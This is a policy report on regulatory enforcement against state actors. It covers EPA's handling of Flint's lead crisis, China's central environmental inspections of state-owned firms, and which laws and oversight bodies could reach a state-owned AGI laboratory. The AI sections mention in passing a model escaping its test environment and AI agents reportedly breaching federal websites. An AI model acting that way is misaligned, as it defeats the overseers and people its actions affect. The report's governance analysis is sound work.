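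Region 5 believed that the law barred it from issuing an emergency order while the state was taking some action. It also valued its partnership with MDEQ. Since at least 2010 it had approved what MDEQ called "disinvestments", federal requirements that the state would temporarily stop enforcing to save money. MDEQ no longer issued violations when test results were late or when a city failed to submit the form showing where it had sampled for lead. A contractor told EPA in 2010 that the state should reconsider, but the number of disinvestments rose from 10 that year to 11 by 2015.

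The regional office also responded poorly to the public. It received 87 complaints about Flint's water before the order, 30 of them mentioning lead, and typically replied with a form letter referring people back to MDEQ or the city. Staff told the auditors that colour and smell are poor indicators of lead, which is generally true. But the office had no system for noticing that so many complaints were coming from one city.

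### Whether the law allowed or required earlier action

The law almost certainly allowed EPA to act. In *Coordinating Coordination Requirements in Environmental Emergency Action Provisions*, a note in the New York University Law Review, Brau (2025) traces the statute's words "have not acted" to a 1974 House committee that wanted to protect effective local efforts but not ineffective ones. In *Trinity American Corp. v. EPA* (1998), a federal appeals court held that EPA may act if it reasonably concludes that the state's efforts are not protecting public health. EPA had taken the same view in its 1991 guidance, so Region 5 misread a rule that its own agency had already explained.

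Brau warns that a judge who reads the drinking water law literally could conclude that any state action blocks EPA, because Congress removed a similar phrase from the Clean Air Act in 1990 but left it in the drinking water law. No court has ruled that way, and EPA repeated its broader reading in 2018 guidance. Brau recommends making the emergency powers in different environmental laws consistent.

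It is much harder to argue that EPA had to act. Section 1431 permits EPA to act, and two federal trial judges, in *Burgess v. United States* (2019) and *In re Flint Water Cases* (2020), accepted that it leaves the agency a choice. Section 1414, on ordinary enforcement, is stricter. If EPA finds a violation in a state with primacy, it must notify the state and the utility, and if the state has not begun appropriate enforcement after 30 days, EPA must issue an order or sue. But the duty begins with a formal finding, and the Act sets no deadline for making one, so an EPA office can put it off indefinitely while it keeps discussing the rule with the state.

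In December 2016 Congress required EPA to warn residents within 24 hours if a city exceeds the lead limit and neither the city nor the state has told them. This requirement would not have helped in June 2015, because it depends on accurate official sampling, and Flint's official result never exceeded the limit of 15 parts per billion before the city returned to Detroit water.

### Settlements, pipes and the end of the order

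The Safe Drinking Water Act lets citizens sue for compliance but not for damages, so residents who wanted compensation sued officials for violating their constitutional right to bodily integrity. A federal appeals court let that claim proceed in January 2019, and the Michigan Supreme Court did the same for similar claims under the state constitution in July 2020. The state announced a settlement the next month.

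Judge Judith Levy approved the final settlement, worth about $626 million, in November 2021. The state pays $600 million, so Michigan's taxpayers bear most of the cost. The city's insurers pay $20 million, and a hospital and an engineering firm pay the rest. Nearly 80 per cent of the settlement is for people who were children at the time. In April 2024, ten years after the city switched its water source, residents had still received nothing. Two other engineering companies, Veolia and LAN, settled separately for smaller sums. The state's criminal cases against officials collapsed.

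Residents also sued EPA for negligence. Federal law protects agencies from negligence suits when the suits challenge choices that involve judgment and rest on public policy. The judges in the 2019 and 2020 cases agreed that EPA had a choice, but both refused to dismiss the claims. No court appears to have ordered EPA to pay.

Flint replaced its lead pipes because of a citizen suit. Local pastors, a resident and two national campaign groups sued the city and state in January 2016. A settlement in March 2017 required the city to replace its lead and galvanised steel service lines within three years, with state and federal money. The city missed the deadline, and a judge held it in contempt in March 2024. EPA lifted its emergency order in May 2025, more than nine years after issuing it. That July, the state told the court that the replacements were complete, with nearly 11,000 lines replaced.

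EPA's reforms also took time. Its auditors began a follow-up in 2021 (Davis 2021, *Notification of Audit*) and concluded in May 2022 that the agency had still not fully carried out their 2018 recommendations.

### How far Flint can stand for other cities

Flint is a poor basis for estimating how often higher governments fail to act. People studied it because the failure was so bad, and nobody writes a report when a regional office stops a similar mistake with a telephone call. Flint was also run by emergency managers, which is unusual.

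The relationship between EPA and the state was ordinary, though. Nearly every state has primacy, and the auditors found that EPA's regions rarely issued emergency orders to cities in those states. Most emergency orders went to businesses and federal facilities, and the vast majority were in Wyoming or on tribal land, where EPA enforces the law directly. These figures come from an incomplete public database.

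Two later cases suggest that EPA became more willing to act, but they don't suggest that its orders are enough. It issued an emergency order to Jackson, Mississippi, in March 2020, after deciding that the state's informal enforcement was inadequate, but the city still lost reliable running water two years later. In Benton Harbor, Michigan, lead exceeded the federal limit from 2018, under the same state department as in Flint, which had been renamed. EPA ordered the city to act in November 2021, about two months after campaigners petitioned the agency.

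An emergency order would also have come too late to prevent most of the exposure in Flint. Residents drank river water for nearly 18 months, and 14 of those had passed when Del Toral finished his report. An order in June 2015 could have brought bottled water and filters months sooner. The best chance to prevent the exposure came before April 2014, when the state could have refused to approve the switch until the plant was ready to control corrosion.

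## Enforcing environmental law against state-owned companies in China

China's local environment bureaus often have too little power over plants owned by the central government, even when they want to punish them. The law allows the bureaus to fine polluters, but the plants' managers answer to the central government, not to the city. This differs from Flint, where regulators had the power to act but were slow to use it.

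The central government owned about 120 large companies in 2010, including the biggest producers of oil and electricity. A commission called SASAC holds them on the state's behalf. In *Central Protectionism in China*, Eaton and Kostka (2017) studied these companies' compliance with environmental law, using more than 190 interviews and a database of 2,370 violations between 2004 and 2016. Six companies, four in electricity and two in oil and gas, accounted for 62 per cent of the violations. In Shandong, the province with the most cases, large coal power stations often failed to use the scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide from their chimney gas.

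Most of the records came from local bureaus, so the database omits anything the bureaus missed or withheld. It also contains no private firms, and Eaton and Kostka say it cannot show whether central companies break the law more often than others.

### Why a city bureau struggles

Chinese officials and the heads of state companies hold ranks on the same scale, and a company's head can outrank the regulator. One Chinese scholar of regulation compared the regulator to a cat whose mouse "is bigger than the cat". Eaton and Kostka report that 54 heads of central companies had the full rank of a minister in 2010. Other accounts usually put those companies one grade lower, but their heads would still far outrank the director of a city's environment bureau.

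The companies also supply things the city needs. In a district of Shanxi province, officials wanted two state-owned power companies to save energy. They appealed without success to the city, then the province, then the parent company's headquarters in Beijing. They also worried that pushing the companies too hard would lead to power cuts.

The companies get their strongest support from their owner. SASAC and the Communist Party's personnel department evaluate company heads every year without the environment ministry's involvement. Until about 2010, the main criteria were profit and return on equity. A personnel manager at one oil company said that environmental performance still mattered little for promotion after that. The manager described a leak of 200 tons of a pollutant for which the official in charge received 18 months' probation.

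Local environmental bureaus have occasionally prevailed against state-owned companies. In 2013 the bureau in Anqing fined the oil company Sinopec 90,000 yuan after an accident at its plant there. The plant's general manager sat on the city's standing committee, but the bureau's new director was a former vice-mayor who had cultivated support in the ministry, and residents had posted pictures of the pollution online. Sinopec paid the fine, which was trivial for a company that ranked third in the world by revenue that year.

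In Shaanxi, a subsidiary of PetroChina refused to pay more than 110 million yuan in pollution fees and 850 million in compensation after years of oil leaks. The province's vice-governor failed to settle the matter. In October 2013 officials persuaded a district court to freeze 22 of the oil field's bank accounts, and the company resumed negotiations. The local court had more effect than the vice-governor, although it unfroze the accounts once talks resumed.

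### What the data show about ownership

The earliest good evidence concerns pollution charges, which the central government set by formula and city bureaus collected. Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003), in *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation*, compared what several hundred factories in the city of Zhenjiang paid between 1993 and 1997 with what they owed under the formula. The average factory paid about 96 per cent. After adjusting for industry, profits, discharges and other differences, state-owned factories paid a share six to seven percentage points lower than private ones. Collectively owned factories, which often belonged to a township or neighbourhood, paid a share eight to twelve points lower than private ones, so private firms were the exception in having to pay nearly everything they owed.

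The same study estimated that state factories discharged less than private ones relative to the legal limits. One of the two estimates is implausibly large, and Wang and colleagues call these results indicative rather than definitive. Only 4 per cent of the factories were large, so the study also provides little evidence about companies like Sinopec.

Two later studies also give mixed evidence. *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* found lower sulphur dioxide emissions where state firms were more dominant in a province's economy, but only in some provinces, and provincial averages cannot show which firms were cleaner. *Polluting thy neighbor* (2016) describes private firms as more sensitive to enforcement than state firms. It also found that provinces collected pollution charges most leniently in their furthest downstream county, where polluted water soon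 flows into the next province.

Many managers of Chinese state-owned companies hope for a post in government, which gives them a reason to obey that managers of American water utilities don't have. Whether this makes their companies pollute less depends on what their superiors reward.

### Bigger fines and a longer chain of command

A revised Environmental Protection Law, passed in 2014 and in force from January 2015, removed the cap on pollution fines and let bureaus fine a polluter again for each day it ignored an order to stop. If Anqing had been able to repeat its 90,000 yuan fine daily for a month, Sinopec would have owed 2.7 million yuan. That is still small for Sinopec, but a daily fine keeps growing until the company complies, like the fine that forced Yonkers to act. In 2015 the city of Zibo used the daily fine against Chalco, a central company that makes aluminium.

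Daily fines still depend on a bureau being willing to impose them. City governments controlled their bureaus' budgets and staff, and could tell them to leave an important employer alone. In September 2016 the central authorities ordered provincial bureaus to become the main managers of the city bureaus and their budgets. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, note that city governments kept some influence and that provinces introduced the change gradually.

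The transfer reduces a mayor's power to protect a local firm, but it is less effective against a centrally owned company, whose head may outrank provincial officials as well as city ones. In one of Eaton and Kostka's cases, the steelmaker Angang ignored the Liaoning provincial bureau's order to stop production.

### How a central inspection runs

The central inspections, which began with a decision in July 2015, deal with the problem of rank directly. Ministerial-level officials usually lead the teams and report to a group under a vice-premier, according to China Daily (2026).

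1. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, approve a batch of inspections. Each team draws mainly on the environment ministry and the Party's central office. The province may learn of the visit only days before it starts.
2. The team stays for about a month. It opens a telephone hotline and a mailbox for complaints, makes unannounced visits to plants and checks how the local bureau handles the complaints it passes on.
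3. The ministry publishes bad cases while the team is still there. In June 2025 it criticised cities in Shandong and elsewhere for letting in polluting industries without limits on capacity, China Daily reported.
4. The team reports its findings. The province has about 30 working days to send the central leadership a plan that answers each one, and must publish it.
5. The team passes evidence about individual officials to the Party bodies that manage their careers, which can warn, demote or dismiss them.
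6. Inspectors may come back to see whether the repairs are real. In 2018 they returned to 20 provinces.

The first round covered every province by the end of 2017. According to figures that Shen and colleagues quote, inspectors handled about 135,000 complaints, and the authorities punished some 29,000 companies and fined them 1.43 billion yuan in total. The fines averaged only about 49,000 yuan per company. The authorities also detained 1,527 people and disciplined 18,199 officials. Fewer than 5 per cent of those officials were county leaders or more senior, so most of those disciplined were low-ranking.

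A visit by a central inspection team can change how local governments treat a company. In the city of Guiyang, the local government had paid for pollution control at Laoganma, a private maker of chilli sauce and a large taxpayer, and had signed a contract limiting inspections by its own bureau. The central team arrived in April 2017 and received 19 complaints about greasy fumes in three days. The city and the province then pressed the company until, according to reports, it upgraded its equipment and moved the factory.

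In 2019 the inspectors began visiting central companies themselves, starting with China Minmetals and China National Chemical Corporation. Later teams inspected the four companies on the State Council's 2024 list, which included Sinopec and PetroChina's parent, CNPC. In May 2025 they inspected three power companies, Huaneng, Datang and State Power Investment, according to China Policy's *New round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules*. Four of the six companies with the most violations in Eaton and Kostka's database therefore had inspectors in their headquarters within the space of a year.

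The teams also inspect government departments. In 2020 one team spent a month at the National Energy Administration. The team's report accused the agency of having "violated relevant regulations", according to Carbon Brief's *Could an environmental inspector's criticisms accelerate China's climate policies?* Inspectors found 121 coal mines producing 30 per cent more than their approvals allowed, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s energy watchdog under fire over pollution failures*.

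New regulations in 2025 replaced the 2019 rules on central environmental inspections and gave the inspections a higher legal status. By August 2026 the inspection teams had covered every province three times and assigned 6,475 repair tasks, according to Xinhua's *中央生态环境保护督察已实现三轮全覆盖督察* (2026). A new Ecological and Environmental Code, which includes provisions on the inspections, took effect on 15 August. Xinhua's *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections* (2026) reported that the latest teams went to the housing and agriculture ministries in October.

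### After the inspectors leave

Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, measured sulphur dioxide near 973 coal power plants in 89 cities between 2014 and 2018. Every province was due for inspection, in an order that did not depend on how polluted it was, so they could compare plants in inspected cities with plants in cities not yet inspected. In their published estimates, concentrations were 25 to 52 per cent lower during an inspection and reverted by 54 to 62 per cent afterwards. The 2020 draft found that they returned fully to their old level within about eight months.

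Around four in five of the plants already had scrubbers when the inspectors came. By one estimate, running a scrubber can cost a generator a quarter of its profit margin. The plants seem to have switched theirs on for the visit and off afterwards. State and private plants cut pollution by similar amounts during the inspections. But in roughly the first three months after the inspectors left, pollution rebounded faster at plants under the national or a provincial government than at the others. Karplus and Wu suggest that managers who outranked the city expected no further trouble once the central inspectors had gone.

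Rank explains only part of the rebound, because private plants with scrubbers also polluted more after the visit. Their increase was about two-thirds as large as that of the plants that outranked the city. Karplus and Wu add, in a 2021 brief with the same title, that letting citizens complain during a visit did not make the improvement last.

Other studies disagree about how much inspections improve air quality and for how long. 唐, 万 and 杨 (2025), in *中央环保督察的异质性减排效应与政策时效性*, used hourly readings from 1,577 monitors and found that firms moved production to late at night during inspections, and that the growth rate of pollution rose sharply when the teams left. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found a lasting effect, mainly on sulphur dioxide and coarse particles. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve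 Air Quality?* found no significant fall in sulphur dioxide, though particles and carbon monoxide declined. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring city-wide air, which traffic, heating and weather also affect, instead of air beside a known plant.

The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from Shen and colleagues, who argue that repeated inspections work differently from a single one because firms expect the teams to return. They matched chimney monitors with company records for 16,870 firm-years between 2014 and 2018. The average firm broke a daily limit 109 times a year, counting three pollutants separately, but bureaus punished only 29 per cent of firms in a given year. Before the inspections, firms that produced a larger share of their city's output committed more violations than firms of the same size elsewhere in the province, but not afterwards.

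Shen and colleagues' result shows that locally important firms lost an advantage, which is compatible with Karplus and Wu's finding that pollution near power plants rebounded. It does not show that central companies lost theirs, because the study measured a firm's importance to its city and held ownership constant. Daily fines and tighter emission standards also took effect in the same years.

For central companies, the evidence comes mostly from the stock market. Mao, Shi and Li (2025), in *Does Targeted Environmental Regulation have Governance Effectiveness?*, found that shares in listed central companies fell around the dates when their inspections were announced, especially in the most polluting companies. Investors evidently expected the inspections to be costly. The companies then spent more on environmental protection, and their environmental performance improved. The data end in 2022,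 before inspectors reached the oil companies and the big power generators.

All these results also depend on honest monitoring. In September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, called fraud by monitoring agencies a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). The new Code explicitly bans swapping samples and inventing records.

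### Party discipline and its cost

Chinese law allows large fines on central companies, but a city bureau often lacks the standing to impose them. The inspections avoid this problem by working through the Party, which controls the careers of both the mayor who protects a plant and the executive who runs it. A soft budget constraint can weaken the effect of a fine on a state company, but a reprimand goes on the executive's own record and may keep him from his next promotion. A reprimand also doesn't require a prosecutor to prove a crime, which prosecutors elsewhere have failed to do in many cases against officials.

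The drawback is that enforcement depends on what the leadership wants at the time. In March 2015, a few months before it created the inspection teams, the central government let provinces approve the environmental assessments of new coal projects. The provinces approved so many that the central government later had to halt new projects and suspend others. Meanwhile, SASAC kept urging its companies to grow.

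Officials whose careers depend on the leadership also tend to enforce the law where the leadership can see the results. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes research on rivers with central government monitoring stations. Firms just upstream of a station, whose waste would show up in its readings, emitted 57 per cent less than firms just downstream and were 24 per cent less productive. The readings therefore greatly overstated the improvement in the river as a whole.

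Pollution from the power plants rose again even though the ministry was receiving their monitoring data, so monitoring alone was not enough. Karplus and Wu offer several possible reasons, including that the leadership wanted to show effort and direct blame towards local officials. If that was part of the purpose of the visits, they could succeed politically without making the plants cleaner.

Putting the inspections into the Code may make them harder to abandon, but the leadership still approves each batch. A resident near a refinery can call the hotline during the month when a team is in the province, but must rely on the local bureau between visits. No court can order the inspectors to return.

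## Which existing rules would reach a state-owned AGI laboratory

China's inspectors deal with oil and power companies that the state has owned for decades, but no government is publicly known to own a laboratory at the frontier of AGI research. Some own smaller AI developers, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. Governments have also invested in the leading companies. A state-backed Abu Dhabi fund holds shares in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in Anthropic.

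### Steps towards state involvement

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI (Chessen and Martell 2025, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*). Congress is not publicly known to have created one.

President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission is much narrower. It directed the Energy Department to link its supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI models for research. The order compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's aim is to speed up science. The department soon signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

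Federal shareholding is under more active discussion. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax paid in stock, while industry supporters of a government stake had discussed 1 to 5 per cent (Axios, 2026, *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*).

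In a TIME interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier laboratories, but when asked why the government hadn't taken shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By late November the government had taken stakes in 41 companies without a vote in Congress, and Trump was reportedly considering one in the chipmaker Nvidia (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*).

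The day after the interview, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. On 3 December his officials met the companies to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Four forms and who answers for each

A state could own or direct an AGI laboratory in at least four ways, which differ in who is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

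If the laboratory were a government agency, civil servants would build the system and the agency itself would be the operator. Anyone harmed by the agency's negligence could sue the United States, which could invoke the protection for policy choices that EPA invoked over Flint. Staff would not be personally liable for ordinary negligence.

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Because the contractor is the operator, a regulator can fine it and injured people can sue it. But the Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor can escape liability for a dangerous design if the government approved precise specifications, the product matched them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A 1958 law lets some agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work.

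If the state owns shares in a company, the company remains responsible for its own wrongs, and the state, as a shareholder, normally owes nothing for them. A 5 per cent stake would therefore change very little legally. The position is less clear if the state controls the company. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for the purposes of constitutional rights, because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government appointed most of its directors. Even so, Amtrak had no sovereign immunity, because Congress had declared that it was not a government agency.

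When a private firm works under government direction, it is still the operator, but the government can take over some of its decisions. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put government orders first, and protects them from damages or penalties for acts that result from obeying. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on military use of its models. If a firm skipped a safety test to meet a deadline under such an order, it could use the order as a defence, but it would have to show that it skipped the test because of the order.

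### State AI laws

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

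A federal agency would be outside California's law for two reasons. First, the law applies to a "person", and its definition of that term lists companies and other nongovernmental organisations. Second, even if California changed the definition, the agency would be immune unless Congress consented to state regulation, just as Fort Knox was immune from Kentucky's permit requirements. The agency would have similar immunity from New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, and from Illinois's.

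A contractor is a "person", and states can usually apply general laws to federal contractors, but they can't single contractors out or use them to control federal work. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for Hanford's contract workers to win compensation. A federal appeals court had earlier stopped California from imposing its own clean-up standards on a contractor at a former nuclear and rocket testing site near Los Angeles. California's AI law has a better chance of surviving a challenge because it covers all large developers. But it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Energy Department could probably override the law's reporting duties with a contract clause.

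State laws apply to a company with a federal shareholder as they do to any other company. As a shareholder, the government might have a financial interest in weakening those laws. Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over public bodies than the American laws do. Its definition of a "provider" includes public authorities and agencies, so a state laboratory that released a general-purpose model in Europe would have the same duties as OpenAI. The European Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An agency with no turnover would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which is small for a national AGI project.

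The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. The exclusion ends if the same system goes into civilian use. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before release. It would therefore not reach an American or French weapons laboratory that kept its model to itself. Among state-owned laboratories, the Act is most likely to bind a European civilian one that sells access to its model.

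### Workplace and environmental law

Workplace safety rules are the oldest on the list and the only ones that clearly bind a US agency. They cover the laboratory's premises but hardly apply to its models. An inspector could object to exposed wiring in a data centre, but neither OSHA nor the Energy Department has a standard for a model that escapes its test environment.

Air pollution law may constrain a federal laboratory, because training large models takes a great deal of electricity. If the laboratory ran its own gas turbines, as xAI does near Memphis, it would need a state air permit, and neighbours could sue over emissions. The President can exempt a federal source from the Clean Air Act for up to a year at a time, but not from the national standards for new equipment, which cover turbines. A state could therefore delay part of the laboratory's power supply, though only over air pollution.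 A laboratory that bought its electricity from the grid would avoid this.

### The accord and government testing

Under the accord, each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and have an independent board committee oversee the process (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

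Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. The accord would still cover a signatory that sold shares to the government. Government agencies have not signed it and have no boards of directors to form a committee. The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law, but a law that copied its wording would apply only to companies.

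Testing by government institutes has a similar gap. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with developers, and neither can block a release. A voluntary framework that the White House finalised in 2026 lets companies submit models for testing up to 30 days before public release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, by the consultant Goryachev (2026). If a laboratory built a model only for the government, there would be no public release from which to count the 30 days. The President could order an agency to admit the testers, but could also order the testers to stop.

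The table shows how far current rules would reach an American laboratory in each form.

| Rule | Federal agency | Federal site, contractor-run | Company with a federal shareholder | Private firm under federal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws | No | Doubtful; a contract may override them | Yes | Yes, unless a federal order or contract conflicts |
| EU AI Act | Only if it releases a model in the EU | Only if it releases a model in the EU | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, except for purely military or security systems |
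| Workplace safety law | Notices, no fines | Yes, often through the Energy Department | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental law | Yes; fines vary by statute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | No | Only if the contractor has signed | Signatories only, voluntary | Signatories only, voluntary |
| Government testing | If the President wants it | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |

The rules that address the models themselves, in the first two rows and the last two, are weakest when the laboratory is a government agency, the form that gives the state the most control. Nearly all of them still apply when the state holds only a minority stake.

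### What secrecy removes

A government AGI project would probably be classified at least in part, and most of the rules in the table depend on someone outside the project learning what happened. California's law lets developers omit national security information from what they publish. American freedom of information law also exempts classified records.

Secrecy can also block lawsuits. The state secrets privilege ended the Area 51 workers' case and could end one about an AI accident. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), campaigners wanted the Navy to publish an environmental study for a base that could store nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any were there. The Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish a study and that, although the environmental planning law still applied, no court could judge whether the Navy had obeyed it.

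Press coverage would shrink as well. TIME could ask Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, and he threatened the companies with penalties. If a classified laboratory's agents had done the same, a reporter would have needed a source willing to risk prosecution under the Espionage Act.

Staff at a state-owned laboratory can still report dangers, but to fewer people. California protects safety employees at AI companies who report serious dangers to the state or federal authorities. An intelligence employee can go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not to a newspaper. Managers can also retaliate by taking away a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review the merits of that decision. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan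 Project scientists led by James Franck urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but the public could not read their report until after the war.

Private laboratories keep secrets too, and safety requires some secrecy. A thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) could run it without safeguards. But a laboratory can protect its weights without hiding accidents. At Hanford and Fernald, secrecy also kept neighbours from learning about the pollution for years.

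### Would government control make a laboratory safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AGI project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that one would exist by 2027 or 2028, and expected it to look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than outright nationalisation.

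He thinks competing companies would be tempted to race through the most dangerous period, and would have to coordinate to slow down and solve safety problems. He also thinks ordinary regulation could not keep up with events that change every week. In his view, only a government could protect the weights from Chinese spies, and if China stole them, the laboratory's own precautions would no longer matter. He doesn't want chief executives to control what may be the most powerful weapon ever built, and he trusts the checks on elected governments more than company boards. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

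Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, a former Pentagon AI chief, object mainly to a secret and centralised project. They argue that it would concentrate power, make the public more suspicious of AI, and provoke a militarised race that China might win because it builds power plants faster. They would prefer a public, civilian programme like Apollo, which cost roughly 0.4 per cent of the economy a year, about the same share as the Manhattan Project. They also want heavy government investment in safety and security research, so they and Aschenbrenner disagree less about public money than about secrecy and military control.

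Nationalising the laboratories would not end the race with China, which weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about competition. In his example, officials must decide whether to delay a training run by three months when intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The Atomic Energy Commission had no commercial rivals in making plutonium, but the arms race still led it to put production ahead of safety. Many of the checks he trusts, such as courts, also work badly when the facts are secret. His argument about theft is stronger, since a company would struggle to match the protection that a state can give its weapons laboratories.

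Federal shareholding, which Trump has left open, would provide little of what Aschenbrenner wants, because it would not by itself put officials in command or guard the weights. It would also give the government a reason to go easy on the companies. A 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026), and its value would fall if a regulator delayed the company's next model.

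## Designing enforcement for a state-owned AGI laboratory

A government that built an AGI laboratory could write new rules for it and create a body to enforce them. In the United States, the Constitution limits how independent that body could be, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made the limit much stricter.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress has long given the heads of some agencies removal protection, which lets a president dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had this protection when President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025. He alleged no wrongdoing and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

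Slaughter lost *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, so he must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC exercised that power by issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court. A regulator that could refuse to license a training run, or order one to stop, would almost certainly be exercising executive power too.

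Limiting an independent AGI regulator to overseeing a federal laboratory would probably not exempt it from the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Supporters might point to the Court's statement, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate "against private parties". But a body that can order part of the executive branch to stop work takes more control from the President than the FTC did.

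On the same day, the justices made an exception for the central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a 5–4 majority let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because he had not given her a proper chance to answer the accusation. The majority also held that the Constitution allows Congress to protect the bank's governors from removal, since Congress had made the national banks of 1791 and 1816 independent of the President. Roberts relied on the history of banking, and AI regulation has no such history, so it may not be enough to argue that an AGI project's leaders are as tempted to skip safety tests as politicians are to print money.

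Congress can't solve the problem by putting its own officers in charge of enforcement. In 1985 it gave the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office, the GAO, the final say over automatic budget cuts. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress could remove the Comptroller General and so could not let him execute the law. The Comptroller General can still investigate and report. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's summary of *Slaughter*, notes that the President's power to dismiss agency heads under that ruling may not extend to agencies that belong to Congress.

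Outside the central bank, Congress can create a federal overseer that is independent of the President or one that can give orders, but probably not an independent one that can give orders. Judges are independent and can give orders, but someone has to bring them a case first.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has after *Slaughter*. Congress can require Senate approval of a regulator's members, set a quorum, or require more than a simple majority for a decision.

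These rules could be powerful if the law banned large training runs unless a board approved them. Suppose the board has five seats and approval takes four votes. If the President dismisses two members who object, the remaining three cannot approve anything, and the run stays on hold until the Senate confirms a replacement. The law would have to require four votes even when seats are vacant, or three loyal members could approve the run. At the nuclear weapons sites, by contrast, losing a quorum weakened the Safety Board but the plants kept working, because the Board only gave advice.

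No court has tested such a rule since *Slaughter*, and the justices might see it as another way of taking control from the President. The Congressional Research Service also warns that rules like these can make an agency slow or unable to act.

State regulators are another option, since *Slaughter* concerns federal officials. Congress could let a state enforce its own AI rules at a federal laboratory, as it let states enforce hazardous-waste law at Army bases. But the state's inspectors would need security clearances, and the federal government decides who gets them.

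### Eight designs compared

The table applies four questions to the main designs for an American laboratory.

| Design | Who sees the facts | Who can order a stop | Who can overrule | Who appoints and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal authority | Its inspectors, on site | Its head | The department's head or the President | The department |
| Advisory board | Its staff, if the laboratory cooperates | Nobody on the board | The department can reject its advice | President and Senate; Congress pays |
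| Licensing regulator | Inspectors with a right of entry | The regulator | The President, by dismissing members | President and Senate; Congress pays |
| Inspector general | Investigators, unless the department blocks them | Nobody in the office | The department's head can halt some inquiries | Usually President and Senate; Congress pays |
| Congressional body | Its technical staff | Nobody in it, but Congress can withhold money | Congress | Mainly Congress |
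| State regulator | State inspectors with clearances | The state or a judge | The President, if the law allows exemptions | The state |
| Private laboratory with liability | Managers, then courts | Directors or a judge | The government, if it can direct the firm | Shareholders |
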